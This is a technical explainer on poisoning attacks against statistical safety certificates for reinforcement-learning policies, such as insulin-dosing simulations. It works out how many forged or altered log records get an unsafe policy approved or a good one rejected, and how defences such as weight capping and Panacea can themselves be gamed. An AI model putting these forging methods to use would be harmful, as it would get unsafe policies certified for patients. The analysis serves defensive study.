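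Collecting more data restores the test's power but reduces the share of forged records it can tolerate. With a ceiling of 1,000, the test needs about 2.4 million records before a perfect policy typically passes. At that size, about 2,100 forged records, fewer than one in a thousand, are enough to get the unsafe diabetes policy approved. The number of forged records needed to overcome the width grows as √n, so their share of the log shrinks as 1/√n. As the log grows, the total share needed approaches the share given by the level function, which here is about one record in 14,000.

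### A tighter bound breaks sooner

Hoeffding's width is the same whether the weighted returns are nearly identical or scattered from 0 to b. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a bound that uses the sample variance V instead. For values between 0 and b, it becomes

lower bound = average − √( 2V × ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7b × ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

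The proof combines a bound that requires the true variance with a second bound on how far the sample variance can fall below it. Each bound may fail with probability δ/2, which is where the 2/δ comes from. The ceiling now appears only in the last term, which shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n.

In the dosing example, the new bound is clearly better on clean data, where the good high-dose policy passes with around 440 records instead of 740. But it also helps the attacker, who now needs to replace 51 of 1,500 records, instead of 71, for the harmful policy to pass.

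With a huge ceiling the difference is far larger. If k records contribute b each and the rest almost nothing, the average is kb/n and the variance is about kb²/n. Every term in the bound is then proportional to b/n, so both the ceiling and the number of records cancel. With δ = 0.05, the condition for approval is

k ≥ √( 2k × 3.69 ) + 8.6.

The right side is 21.05 for k = 21 and 21.3 for k = 22, so 22 forged records suffice in a log of any length. In logs of up to about 2,100 records, small corrections lower the number to 21 if the ceiling is large enough. The table assumes an extremely large ceiling and an attacker who adds records.

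| Genuine records | Forged records needed, Hoeffding | Forged share, Hoeffding | Forged records needed, empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 16 | 9.6% | 21 |
| 1,500 | 49 | 3.2% | 21 |
| 15,000 | 151 | 1.0% | 22 |
| 150,000 | 475 | 0.32% | 22 |
| 1,500,000 | 1,500 | 0.10% | 22 |

Forged records raise the average, but they also raise the variance, which widens the interval, so the attacker needs more of them. Of the 22 records, the ceiling term accounts for 8.6, and the variance that the forgeries create accounts for nearly all the rest. Ke and Avella Medina find the same complication in classical tests. Their breakdown formulas are exact when a test uses a fixed standard deviation, but give only upper and lower bounds when contamination affects both the estimate and its standard error.

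Hoeffding's bound withstands more forgeries than the empirical Bernstein bound mostly because it approves hardly any policies, so its higher counts are not a good reason to prefer it. With a ceiling of 1,000, Hoeffding's bound needs at least 2.4 million records to approve a perfect policy, while the empirical Bernstein bound needs at least 11,000. Ozisik and Thomas note that their analysis extends to Bernstein bounds, but their experiments use only Hoeffding's.

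### The reviewers' objections

All four NeurIPS reviewers of Ozisik and Thomas's paper eventually supported acceptance, but in their published reviews they raised objections that affect how to interpret the figure of 49.

One reviewer complained that the attack was a worst-case stand-in for real data problems, and that nobody could tell how much worse it was. Ozisik and Thomas answer that a tester should not assume errors are minor when the stakes are high. They also compare the 49 trajectories to a morning of data from a misconfigured insulin pump.

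That comparison is too strong, because a misconfigured pump would match the attack only if it logged the settings with the highest weight, each time with perfect blood glucose. According to the breakdown formula, if the bad records contribute a tenth of the ceiling on average, passing the test takes ten times as many replacements, about 470, or 32% of the log. If they contribute less than 3.2% of the ceiling on average, even a log of only bad records will typically fail the test. The reviewer's doubt was justified for this certificate, though less so for one with a low ceiling and a narrow width.

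Another reviewer found it odd that the study attacked only the safety test and not the choice of evaluation policy. Seldonian algorithms split their data, using one part to choose the evaluation policy and the other to test it. Ozisik and Thomas replied that safety violations come primarily from the test. Corrupting the selection data can make the algorithm choose unsafe policies more often, but an intact test still approves each of them at most 5% of the time.

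This is correct when only the selection data are corrupt. An attacker who can alter both parts gains some advantage from choosing the candidate if the ceiling is small. With a ceiling of 4, the attacker needs 81 forged records to get the unsafe diabetes policy through the test, but only 51 for a policy that falls only slightly short of 0.218. With a huge ceiling, the choice hardly matters because the count is close to 49 for any unsafe policy. The same reviewer suspected that safe algorithms without a separate test would be even easier to fool, but the paper leaves that question open.

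The reviewer also asked what an α above 1 could mean when all values lie between 0 and 1. Ozisik and Thomas agree that only an α between 0 and 1 gives a meaningful guarantee. They treat the large values of α′ as their main finding, arguing that an attacker who can raise the bound by 1 can make the worst policy look like the best. But this works only if the bound starts near the policy's true value. One forged record can raise the bound by 1 if the ceiling is about 1,480, but then the clean bound is below −46. The experiment is more informative than α′ here, because it shows that the attack takes 49 records rather than one.

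Another objection was that importance weights can be unbounded, in which case Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. Ozisik and Thomas assume a finite set of actions and a fixed maximum episode length, which together guarantee that the weights are bounded. For continuous actions, they require the tester to choose an evaluation policy that keeps the weights bounded. The triangular distributions in the diabetes simulation meet this condition as long as their peaks lie inside the range.

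Several reviewers of Ozisik and Thomas's paper found its topic narrow. The area chair recommended acceptance and asked for a better account of the paper's scope and a warning that a mathematical guarantee does not replace medical oversight. The published version includes the warning and notes that the analysis applies wherever someone computes a confidence interval around an importance sampling estimate.

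### Later work on neighbouring attacks

Ozisik and Thomas's attacker forges whole records, and their tester knows the behaviour policy exactly. In practice, the tester often has to estimate that policy from the same log, which gives the attacker a second way to change the weights. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker that exploits this by making small changes to a limited share of the recorded states, chosen for their calculated influence on the final estimate. Changing 3% to 5% of the states produced errors of more than 340% in the estimated value of the best policy in an HIV simulation, and more than 100% in a standard control task.

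Per-decision importance sampling was among the least robust of the five methods Lobo and colleagues tested. It weights each reward only by the actions taken up to that point, and coincides with ordinary importance sampling when the whole reward arrives at the end. The attacks targeted the estimates themselves, with no confidence width subtracted, so the reported percentages do not translate into breakdown counts. Lobo and colleagues do show that an attacker can do serious damage without inventing implausible records, which partly answers the complaint about worst cases.

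*Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2025) restricts the attacker to corrupting a fraction of the rewards. It evaluates a policy from its own runs, so it needs no importance weights. The same restriction to rewards greatly weakens an attack on the Hoeffding certificate when the ceiling is high. If the attacker sets every return in the log to 1, each weighted return equals its importance weight. Those weights average 1, so by the same Markov argument as before, a log with a ceiling of 1,000 still passes at most 3% of the time. In the dosing example, however, the ceiling is 4, and rewriting the returns of 78 high-dose records gets the harmful policy approved. A tester facing large weights should therefore protect the record of actions before the record of rewards.

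*Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) instead changes the average itself. It replaces each weighted return x with e^(−sx), averages these values, and converts the result back with a logarithm. A record with a very large weight then adds almost nothing to the average of exponentials, so it can raise the estimate by only about 1/(ns), however large the weight. When the weighted returns have finite variance, the paper sets s in proportion to 1/√n and shows that a single outlier does not change the estimator's rate of convergence.

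With s = 1/√n and 1,500 records, each forged record can still raise the estimate by about 0.026. If the tester subtracted no width, three forged records would cover the whole 0.073 margin in the diabetes simulation. The paper's error bound also stops shrinking once the number of outliers reaches the order of √n. Limiting each record's influence removes the dependence on the ceiling, but a certificate would still need a width that allows for the forgeries.

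*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) protects the training stage instead, by certifying a lower limit on the return of a policy trained on poisoned data. In one set of runs, with the rewards in 10% of the trajectories poisoned, the trained policy's average return was 68.5 and the certified limit was 48.8. With 20% poisoned, they were 61.0 and 23.2. Such a guarantee can make unsafe candidates rarer, but it doesn't protect against someone forging the records used in the safety test.

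*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the Seldonian test to language models. It calls Seldonian algorithms robust because they do not need to know the distribution of the data. This kind of robustness gives no protection if some of the records come from a different source than the rest.

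## Weighted importance sampling

When weights can be very large, Hoeffding's bound approves almost nothing, so testers often turn to a different estimate. Weighted importance sampling, also called self-normalised importance sampling, divides the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of records:

estimate = (w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ),

where w is a record's importance weight and g its return. Each return now counts in proportion to its record's share of the total weight. The shares add up to 1, so the estimate is a weighted average of the returns and always lies between 0 and 1.

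### What the division gains and costs

In the dosing example with the good high dose, a typical log of 1,500 records has 300 high doses, and both estimators give 0.44. If the log happens to have 330 high doses, the ordinary estimate rises to 0.479, but the weighted estimate rises only to 0.446 because the extra weight raises both its numerator and its denominator.

*Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Jeunen and Gupta, 2026) gives a formula for the variance in large samples. It simplifies to the average of w²(g − v)², divided by n, where v is the policy's value. In the dosing example, the standard deviation is 0.003, compared with 0.020 for the ordinary estimator.

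Weighted importance sampling is biased. With a single record the weight cancels, so the estimate is that record's return, which averages 0.26 (the behaviour policy's value) instead of 0.44 (the evaluation policy's value). The bias shrinks as 1/n and is only about 0.0001 at 1,500 records. If the high dose is harmful, this bias towards the behaviour policy's value makes the evaluation policy look slightly better than it is. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes the estimator as biased but consistent, meaning it converges to the true value as the log grows.

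### Why Hoeffding's bound no longer applies

*Lecture 15* of a Stanford course (Brunskill, 2019) says the standard way to build a safety certificate is to turn the log into n independent, unbiased estimates and then apply a concentration inequality. Weighted importance sampling gives estimates that are neither independent nor unbiased. Each estimate contains the sum of all the weights, so changing one record changes every estimate.

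Ozisik and Thomas also set the ceiling b in Hoeffding's width too low. They use b = 1 because normalised returns never exceed 1. This bounds the estimate, but Hoeffding's inequality needs a bound on each term averaged to produce it. Each term is the record's return multiplied by n times its share of the weight. This is 2 for a high dose in the dosing example, and it could be as large as n.

These violations can matter a great deal on clean data. Suppose the behaviour policy also gives a very high dose once in 2,000 decisions, always with a return of 0. The evaluation policy gives this dose half the time and otherwise chooses between low and high doses as before. The evaluation policy is then worth 0.22, less than the behaviour policy's 0.26. But 47% of logs with 1,500 records contain no very high dose. In those logs the weighted estimate is about 0.44 and the lower bound 0.41, so the test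 approves an unsafe policy 47% of the time instead of at most 5%. The validity breakdown is zero records because the test exceeds its error limit without any corruption. If an attacker can delete one record, the approval rate rises to 83%, because many of the other logs contain only one very high dose.

The weights in these misleading logs average 0.5 when they should average about 1, and dividing by their sum hides the discrepancy. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) analyses a version of the estimator whose denominator cannot fall below τn, for a chosen τ. With τ = 0.9, the lower bound computed from these logs is 0.21, and the test correctly rejects the policy. This floor does not help against a forger, who makes the denominator too large.

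Because the test may break its error rate without any attack, α-security does not apply to it. Ozisik and Thomas therefore define *quasi-α-security*, which requires that, for every attack function m,

Pr( φ(π_e, m(D, k), J(π_b) + α) = True ) ≤ Pr( φ(π_e, D, J(π_b)) = True ).

The right-hand side is the approval rate on clean data instead of δ. If the test is valid on clean data, the new condition implies the old one. Otherwise, it guarantees only that the attack does not raise the approval rate above the clean-data rate once the tester has raised the required level by α. In the very-high-dose example, a quasi-secure test could still approve the unsafe policy 47% of the time.

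For weighted importance sampling, the upper limit on α is slightly above 1 in the worst case. Raising the required level by that much prevents any policy from passing, so the guarantee is vacuous.

### One forged record is enough

Take the unsafe diabetes policy, worth 0.145, and 1,500 genuine weights that sum to about 1,500. Add one fabricated record with a weight of one million and a return of 1. The estimate becomes

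(1,500 × 0.145 + 1,000,000) / (1,500 + 1,000,000) = 0.999.

The width is 0.032, so the lower bound is 0.967. The genuine records now account for only 0.15% of the weight, and the bound would be almost the same if they all had a return of 0.

A less extreme weight is enough for the attack. In the diabetes simulation, a single record with a weight of 209 lifts the bound to the required 0.218. The grid-world requires a weight of about 880 because its required level, 0.797, is closer to 1. Ozisik and Thomas found that one forged record got the unsafe policy approved in both simulations, whereas the ordinary estimator had withstood 48. With their remedy, capping the weights, it took 65 forged records in the diabetes simulation at one setting.

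They caution against concluding that the weighted estimator is more sensitive, because it is also more accurate, so a smaller change is enough to reverse the decision. The comparison below supports this caution. It uses the diabetes values, 1,500 genuine records and an attacker who adds records with the largest possible weight.

| Ceiling b | Forged records needed, ordinary | Forged records needed, weighted | Policy value needed to pass, ordinary | Policy value needed to pass, weighted |
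|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 117 | 104 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 81 | 52 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 61 | 21 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 50 | 3 | 3.4 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 49 | 1 | 31.8 | 0.25 |

The weighted test's width does not depend on the ceiling, so the test keeps its power at every ceiling but makes no allowance for a single record with a large weight. In a very long log, where the widths of both tests shrink to almost zero, the weighted estimator is slightly harder to corrupt. With a ceiling of 1,000, an attacker needs to forge about one record in 11,000 to make the unsafe policy look safe, compared with one in 14,000 for the ordinary estimator.

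One forged record can also get a good policy refused. If the million-weight record has a return of 0, the weighted estimate falls to nearly 0. The ordinary estimate hardly changes, since a return of 0 contributes 0 whatever its weight.

A tester could look for dominant records with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models, describes it as a common diagnostic. For 1,500 records with weights like those in the dosing example, it is 462. The million-weight forgery reduces it to 1.0, which should be easy to detect. A forgery with a weight of 209 reduces it only to 60, or 4% of the log. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, report 655 out of 10,000, or 6.6%, for a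 clean benchmark that they consider only moderately mismatched. A threshold strict enough to catch the smaller forgery would therefore come close to rejecting honest logs.

### An attacker who can only nudge the data

Lobo and colleagues found almost the opposite, with weighted importance sampling among the more robust of the five estimators they attacked. Their attacker can only perturb recorded states, which shifts the estimated behaviour policy and therefore the weights. It cannot invent records.

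The attack uses influence functions, a tool from robust statistics for approximating how an estimate responds to a small change in one data point. For each transition, or step of a trajectory, the attacker computes how fast the value estimate changes as the recorded state moves, including the indirect effect through the re-estimated behaviour policy. The attacker then picks the transitions with the largest influence and moves each in the most damaging direction, up to a fixed distance. Finally, the attacker searches for the most effective step size.

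Lobo and colleagues tested this on simulated cancer and HIV treatment, a continuous grid-world and two standard control tasks, Cartpole and Mountain Car. Of the two errors they highlight, the 340% error for HIV came from Bellman residual minimization, which fits a value function and uses no importance weights, while the 100% error for Mountain Car came from the weighted estimator. The table gives the percentage error for three of the five methods, as 95% confidence intervals over ten data sets.

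| Task | Weighted importance sampling | Per-decision importance sampling | Bellman residual minimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.69 | 9–11 | 0.85–0.97 |
| HIV | 0–0.1 | 1.4–2.4 | 343–441 |
| Grid-world | 0 | 97–98 | 95–98 |
| Cartpole | 0.02–0.05 | 4.5–41 billion | 0 |
| Mountain Car | 100 | 98–99.6 | 0.05–0.07 |

The paper lists the corrupted share for these figures as 1.0, but its text gives 3% to 5%. A separate HIV run at 5% gave similar results, with errors of 334% for Bellman residual minimization and 0.006% for weighted importance sampling. In the listed settings, the attacker also pushes the HIV estimate down, so the 340% error is closer to getting a good policy rejected than to getting a bad one approved.

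A weighted average can never exceed the largest return in the log, whatever the weights. In the dosing example with the harmful high dose, the returns are 0.2 and 0.1, and the policy needs an estimate of 0.212 to pass. No change to the weights can get it approved, but 44 added records with a return of 1 can. Lobo and colleagues' attacker leaves the returns alone, so this bound explains their result better than their suggestion that normalisation limits the importance of any single data point, especially when rewards are spread evenly over a trajectory. That suggestion cannot be true in general, since the forged record in the one-record attack can take over 99.8% of the weight.

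The two rankings therefore apply to different kinds of corruption. Lobo's results apply to a log whose outcomes are trustworthy but whose state measurements may be slightly off. Even then, the damage seems to require deliberate changes, since random changes of the same size caused no significant error. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) uses a corruption model closer to Ozisik and Thomas's, since it allows adaptive corruption with no limit on the size of the changes. Against such an attacker, corrupting a fraction 1/n of the data can be enough to break the weighted estimator.

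### Bounds built for self-normalised weights

Part of the fault lies with the borrowed width, which takes no account of how unequal the weights are. Kuzborskij and colleagues derived a lower bound specifically for the weighted estimator. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−x), the policy's value is at least

B × (estimate − ε) − √( x / (2n) ),

with negative values set to zero. For δ = 0.05, x is 3.69. The factor B corrects for bias and is close to 1 when the policies are similar. The allowance for chance is

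ε = √( 2(V + U) × (x + ½ ln(1 + V/U)) ).

V measures how much the estimate could change if the tester redrew the records one at a time, and U is the expected value of V under the behaviour policy. V is of order 1/n when all the weights are similar and about 1 when one record holds nearly all the weight.

With V = 1, ε is at least √(2 × 3.69) = 2.7, far more than any estimate can be, so the lower bound is 0. The forgery that gave a bound of 0.967 with Hoeffding's width therefore no longer gets a policy approved. Forging several records with enormous weights doesn't work either, because V is computed in log order, using the observed weights only up to the current record, so the first enormous weight counts as dominant even if others follow.

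An attacker has to spread the weight over many moderate records instead. In the dosing example, the formula implies that about 250 added records would get the harmful policy approved, compared with 75 for ordinary importance sampling with Hoeffding's bound. Much of this tolerance again comes from a wide interval, which is also why the good policy needs about 5,300 records to pass instead of 740. A single dominant record can still drive the bound to zero and get any good policy refused.

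These figures only illustrate the formula, because the theorem does not cover the dosing example. The original proof contained an error in the bias term, and the correction assumes that exactly one action in each situation earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. This assumption fits classification problems but not graded returns such as blood glucose scores. Kuzborskij and colleagues also leave tasks with several successive decisions to future work. Within its scope, the bound stayed below the true value in all 100 repetitions of a synthetic test, and using it to choose among three policies identified the best one in every trial of another.

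This protection depends on computing the width from the observed weights. Kuzborskij and colleagues also give a simpler bound, based on Chebyshev's inequality, whose width depends only on the average squared weight expected under the behaviour policy. Suppose the behaviour policy gives a particular dose once in 10¹² decisions and the evaluation policy gives it once in a million. The dose then has a weight of a million but adds only 1 to that average. If an attacker adds one record of this dose, with a return of 1, to the log of the harmful policy, the Chebyshev bound is about 0.40, well above the required 0.18. On clean data, this bound was too loose to select any policy in seven of eight real data sets. *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (2026) derives sharper guarantees, but they also depend on the divergence between the two distributions rather than on the observed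 weights, so a forged record would not widen the interval.

Jeunen and Gupta's additive baseline also reduces the variance, but without dividing by the sum of the weights. The tester subtracts a baseline β from every return before weighting it, then adds β back to the average. Jeunen and Gupta prove that, in large samples, the error with the best baseline is no larger than that of weighted importance sampling. If the tester fixes β before seeing the data, the terms stay independent and the estimate stays unbiased, so the empirical Bernstein bound applies.

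With β = 0.5 in the dosing example, the good policy passes with about 200 records instead of 440. At 1,500 records, an attacker has to replace 56 to get the harmful policy approved, slightly more than the 51 needed without a baseline. A forged record now contributes 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2 instead of 4, but a genuine high dose contributes 4 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −1.6, so overwriting one still raises the total by 3.6. With an extremely large ceiling, the number of added records needed rises from 22 to 33. However, the baseline makes it easier to sabotage a good policy by adding records, because a forged high dose with a return of 0 now contributes −2 instead of 0.

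## Capping large importance weights

When a few trajectories can have enormous weights, the ordinary importance-sampling certificate approves almost no policies, and a single forged record defeats the weighted version. A direct remedy is for the tester to pick a cap c, lower every larger weight to c, and compute the bound with c as the maximum.

### The 2015 bound

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, proved that such a bound is valid. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent weighted returns, none of them negative, each with an expected value of at most μ. The tester fixes c before seeing them and sets Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c). Let V be the sample variance of the Yᵢ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

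μ ≥ average of Y − √( 2V × ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c × ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

This is the empirical Bernstein bound with the cap in place of the ceiling. The full theorem allows a different cap for each record, which helps when several behaviour policies produced the log.

Lowering some values can only lower their mean, so the expected value of Y is at most μ. Each Y divided by c lies between 0 and 1, so Maurer and Pontil's inequality gives a lower bound on the mean of Y, which is also a lower bound on μ. The guarantee therefore holds however low the cap is, though a cap that is too low makes the bound looser.

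This argument holds only for lower bounds. If a certificate has to show that a cost is small, capping the weighted costs lowers the estimate and makes the policy look safer than it is. For upper bounds, Thomas recommends flipping the returns before weighting them, then converting a lower bound on the flipped values into an upper bound on the original returns.

In the dosing example with the good high dose, the ceiling is 4, but no genuine weighted return exceeds 2. If the tester has reason to set c = 2 in advance, the average stays at 0.44, and the good policy passes with about 300 records instead of 440. The cap also halves the largest weighted return a forged record can contribute, so an attacker has to replace 79 records instead of 51 to get the harmful policy approved with a log of 1,500. This cap improves both tolerance and power, whereas doubling the confidence width earlier improved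 tolerance but reduced power.

### The Mountain Car comparison

Thomas and colleagues tested the bound on a simplified version of Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley within 20 steps. They collected 100,000 trajectories from a mediocre policy to evaluate an improved one. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316. The largest possible was about 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion, because a ratio of just under 3 could in principle occur at all 20 steps.

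| Method | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Capped bound | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

(The two large negative figures correspond to a ceiling of about 1.5 billion, somewhat less than the stated one, but this makes no practical difference.)

Anderson's bound, a form of trimming, depends on the largest observed value instead of the largest possible one. The capped bound worked best with a cap of around 100. A higher cap widens the interval, and a lower one reduces the average too much.

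The capped bound can also detect fairly small improvements. In an advertising simulator built from a large company's web traffic, the old policy produced 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one 0.086. With 2 million trajectories, the capped bound was 0.077, enough to certify an improvement, whereas Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22.

### About a hundred forged records

With a cap of 100 and 100,000 records, one forged record can raise the average by at most 100/100,000, or 0.001. Suppose the required level in the Mountain Car example were 0.244. The evaluation policy, whose value is about 0.19, would then be unsafe, and an attacker would have to raise the bound from 0.154 to 0.244. Raising the average by that much takes 90 forged records. Because the forgeries also add variance, which lowers the bound, the attacker needs about 100, or 0.1% of the log.

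Without a cap, 22 forged records would be enough for the policy to pass the empirical Bernstein test. The cap raises that number to about 100 and makes a useless lower bound informative.

The cap makes forgeries harder to spot. An attacker no longer gains anything extra from a weight in the billions, since any weighted return of 100 or more has the same effect. The genuine log contains values up to 316, so forged records can stay within the range of the real ones.

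### Attacking the choice of cap

The count of about 100 assumes that the attacker cannot influence the cap, but Thomas and colleagues choose the cap from the data. They use a separate twentieth of the records for this, so that the theorem still applies, and pick the cap that maximises the lower bound they predict for the rest. They require the cap to be at least 1 and call the scheme "ad hoc".

On clean data the separation works, but it gives an attacker a second target. Suppose j forged records with an enormous weighted return are in the part used to choose the cap. For large caps, each term in the predicted bound is proportional to c, and the prediction keeps rising with c if

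j − 0.45 − √( 0.39j ) > 0.

The 0.45 comes from the ceiling term, and the square root comes from the variance the forgeries create. For j = 1, the left side is −0.08, so one forged record is not quite enough to make the tester raise the cap. For j = 2, it is 0.67, so the tester raises the cap to the value of the forged records.

An enormous cap leaves the rest of the log almost unprotected, because the test becomes the ordinary empirical Bernstein test, which an attacker can defeat with 22 forged records. An attacker who knows how the tester will split the log therefore needs 24 records with a weighted return of at least 150,000. If the tester splits the log at random after the attack, an attacker who adds 34 records has a slightly better than even chance of getting at least two into the smaller part.

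Making an excellent policy fail is even easier. If the attacker plants two such records in the smaller part and none in the larger, the lower bound falls far below zero.

In the dissertation, Thomas uses a fifth of the log, instead of a twentieth, to choose the cap. The prediction then rests on more records, and the attacker has to plant six forged records in that part instead of two. Thomas also describes an earlier method by Léon Bottou and colleagues (2013), which takes the fifth-largest weight in the log as its threshold and sets all weights at or above it to zero. This breaks the rule against choosing the threshold from the same data it is applied to, so the guarantee is only approximate. The method also gives little protection against an attacker, who can use five forged records to set the threshold and pass the test with 22 more whose weights are just below it.

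The safest repair is to fix the cap before anyone collects the data. If that is impractical, a cap set at a quantile is much harder to move than one chosen to maximize a predicted bound, because two forged records can shift the quantile past at most two genuine ones. *Robust Online and Distributed Mean Estimation Under Adversarial Data Corruption* (2022) uses quantiles to set its thresholds, splitting the sample in two and allowing for a known share of corrupted records. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) uses a similar split-sample estimator in reinforcement learning.

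### Panacea: a cap set from the expected attack

Ozisik and Thomas designed Panacea to protect against forged records. The tester specifies k, the number of records an attacker may have added, and α, the amount by which the attack may shift the lower bound. Panacea calculates a cap from k and α and applies it to the importance weights, so it does not need the returns.

Let s be the amount by which k extra records shrink Hoeffding's width when the ceiling is 1:

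s = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) − √( ln(1/δ) / (2(n + k)) ).

For ordinary importance sampling, the cap is

c = α / ( s + k/(n + k) ).

This is the formula for α′ from the Hoeffding analysis, solved for the ceiling. For weighted importance sampling, the cap is

c = w_min × (α − s) / ( k × (1 − α + s) ),

where w_min is the smallest importance weight any trajectory can have. Ozisik and Thomas prove that, if the attacker adds no more than k records, the test is secure with the chosen α in the ordinary case and quasi-secure in the weighted case. The attacker's best strategy remains the same even if they know that the tester uses Panacea.

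The diabetes and grid-world experiments were repeated with up to 150 forged records added to 1,500 genuine ones. At each step, Panacea was given the true number of forgeries. The table gives the number of forgeries at which the unsafe policy passed.

| Estimator | α | Diabetes | Grid-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no cap | – | 49 | 49 |
| Ordinary, Panacea | 5 | 49 | 50 |
| Ordinary, Panacea | 1 | 53 | 55 |
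| Ordinary, Panacea | 0.5 | 59 | 68 |
| Ordinary, Panacea | 0.1 | Never | Never |
| Weighted, no cap | – | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted, Panacea | 1 | 1 | Never |
| Weighted, Panacea | 0.5 | 65 | Never |
| Weighted, Panacea | 0.01 | 65 | Never |

For the ordinary estimator, the three larger values of α barely improve on having no cap. Overcoming the width still takes about 47 records, whatever the cap. Lowering the cap increases only the number of records needed to cover the margin, and that number becomes large only when the cap is small.

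With α = 0.1, the unsafe diabetes policy would never pass, even with more than 150 forgeries. Its lower bound peaks at about 0.20, below the required 0.218, because Panacea keeps lowering the cap as the stated number of forgeries rises.

The tester has to guess k, the number of forged records. A tester who assumes 49 forgeries and sets α = 0.1 gets a cap of 3.1, and at that cap the unsafe policy passes with 91 forged records. Ozisik and Thomas suggest estimating k from the known error rates of the software that processes the data. Those rates measure accidental errors, so they are a poor guide to how many records an attacker would forge.

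### The price of Panacea

Panacea's guarantee requires the tester to add α to the required level, but in the experiments the lower bound only had to reach the original level. The original level was enough to show how the attack works, but it does not fully protect against policies that are nearly safe. Suppose the cap is 3.1 and a policy worth just under 0.218 has capped returns that are almost always 0 or 3.1. An attacker with 49 forged records can then get it approved about 40% of the time. This rate falls below 5% only if the tester adds α to the required level.

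The next table shows the value a policy needs to pass with a typical clean log of 1,500 records, if the tester assumes 49 forgeries. The figures are for policies whose weights never exceed the cap. Other policies need an even higher value.

| α | Cap | Width | Value needed at the original level | Value needed with α added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.098 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 15.6 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 1.21 |
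| 1 | 31.1 | 0.98 | 1.20 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 155.6 | 4.92 | 5.13 | 10.13 |

A policy's value cannot exceed 1, so among these settings only α = 0.1 gives a usable certificate with the full guarantee. Even then, a policy needs a value of 0.42 to be certified, almost twice the current policy's 0.218.

The cap can also reduce the estimate for a good policy. In the dosing example, the same cap of 3.1 lowers the weight of a high dose from 4 to 3.1. The good policy's average falls from 0.44 to 0.35, and its lower bound from 0.314 to 0.253. The required level is 0.26, so the policy fails the test even before the tester adds α. The cap also raises the number of added records needed to get the harmful policy approved, from 75 to 92. Capping the weighted returns at 2 instead would have left the good policy's average unchanged, because the weighted return of a high dose is only 4 × 0.5 = 2.

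Assuming a weaker attack can make the test less useful. With α = 0.1 and one expected forgery, the formula gives a cap of 148 and a width of 4.7, so a typical log cannot pass, whatever the policy. Panacea chooses the largest cap that keeps the attack's effect within α, without accounting for how the cap affects power. A tester could use a smaller cap and still satisfy the guarantee.

Ozisik and Thomas did not measure how often good policies still pass. Both evaluation policies in their experiments were unsafe, so refusing them was always correct. They acknowledge that a lower cap makes the test more likely to keep the old policy. A reviewer of their paper asked whether the way the cap depends on α and k might prevent the method from being useful in practice, and their experiments do not resolve this.

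### The weighted version stops evaluating the new policy

Capping causes a more fundamental problem for weighted importance sampling. If α is at most 0.5, the cap is always below w_min, the smallest possible weight. With 49 expected forgeries, for example, the formula sets the cap at about 2% of w_min for α = 0.5 and about 0.02% for α = 0.01. Panacea then lowers every weight in the log to the same number, which cancels when the estimator divides by the sum of the weights. The result is the plain average of the logged returns, which estimates the behaviour policy's value.

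This explains why both values of α gave 65 in the diabetes simulation. With a plain average of 0.218, an attacker would need to add 62 records with perfect returns to pass the test, close to the reported 65. In the grid-world, the average return is already 0.797, so a forged return of 1 raises it much less, and the attack would take about 250 records. Ozisik and Thomas tried only up to 150.

Such a test cannot distinguish a good policy from a bad one. On clean diabetes data, its lower bound is about 0.19 for every evaluation policy, so even a perfect policy fails except in the rare log with unusually high returns. The rise from 1 to 65 forged records therefore does not show how well capping protects a working certificate.

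In the diabetes simulation with α = 1, however, the cap is about 95,000 times the smallest weight if the tester expects one forgery. That is effectively no cap, and one forged record is again enough.

### Bounds that avoid a cap

Capping does not always make the estimate more accurate, even on clean data. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested caps of 5, 10 and 50 on data sets where the true policy values are known and the weights cannot exceed 50. The median change in accuracy relative to no cap was zero for every cap, and a cap of 10 helped in at most a quarter of cases. A certificate can still benefit from a cap that leaves the estimate unchanged, because the certificate's width depends on the largest value a record could have.

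*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives bounds that need neither a cap nor a known maximum weight. In the paper's simulations, they were tighter than the 2015 bound. To test whether a policy could be worth only v, the tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets a little on each record. A weighted return of x multiplies the money by 1 + λ(x − v), where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing the record. If the policy is worth v, the money is unlikely to grow much, so the tester rules out v once the money reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05.

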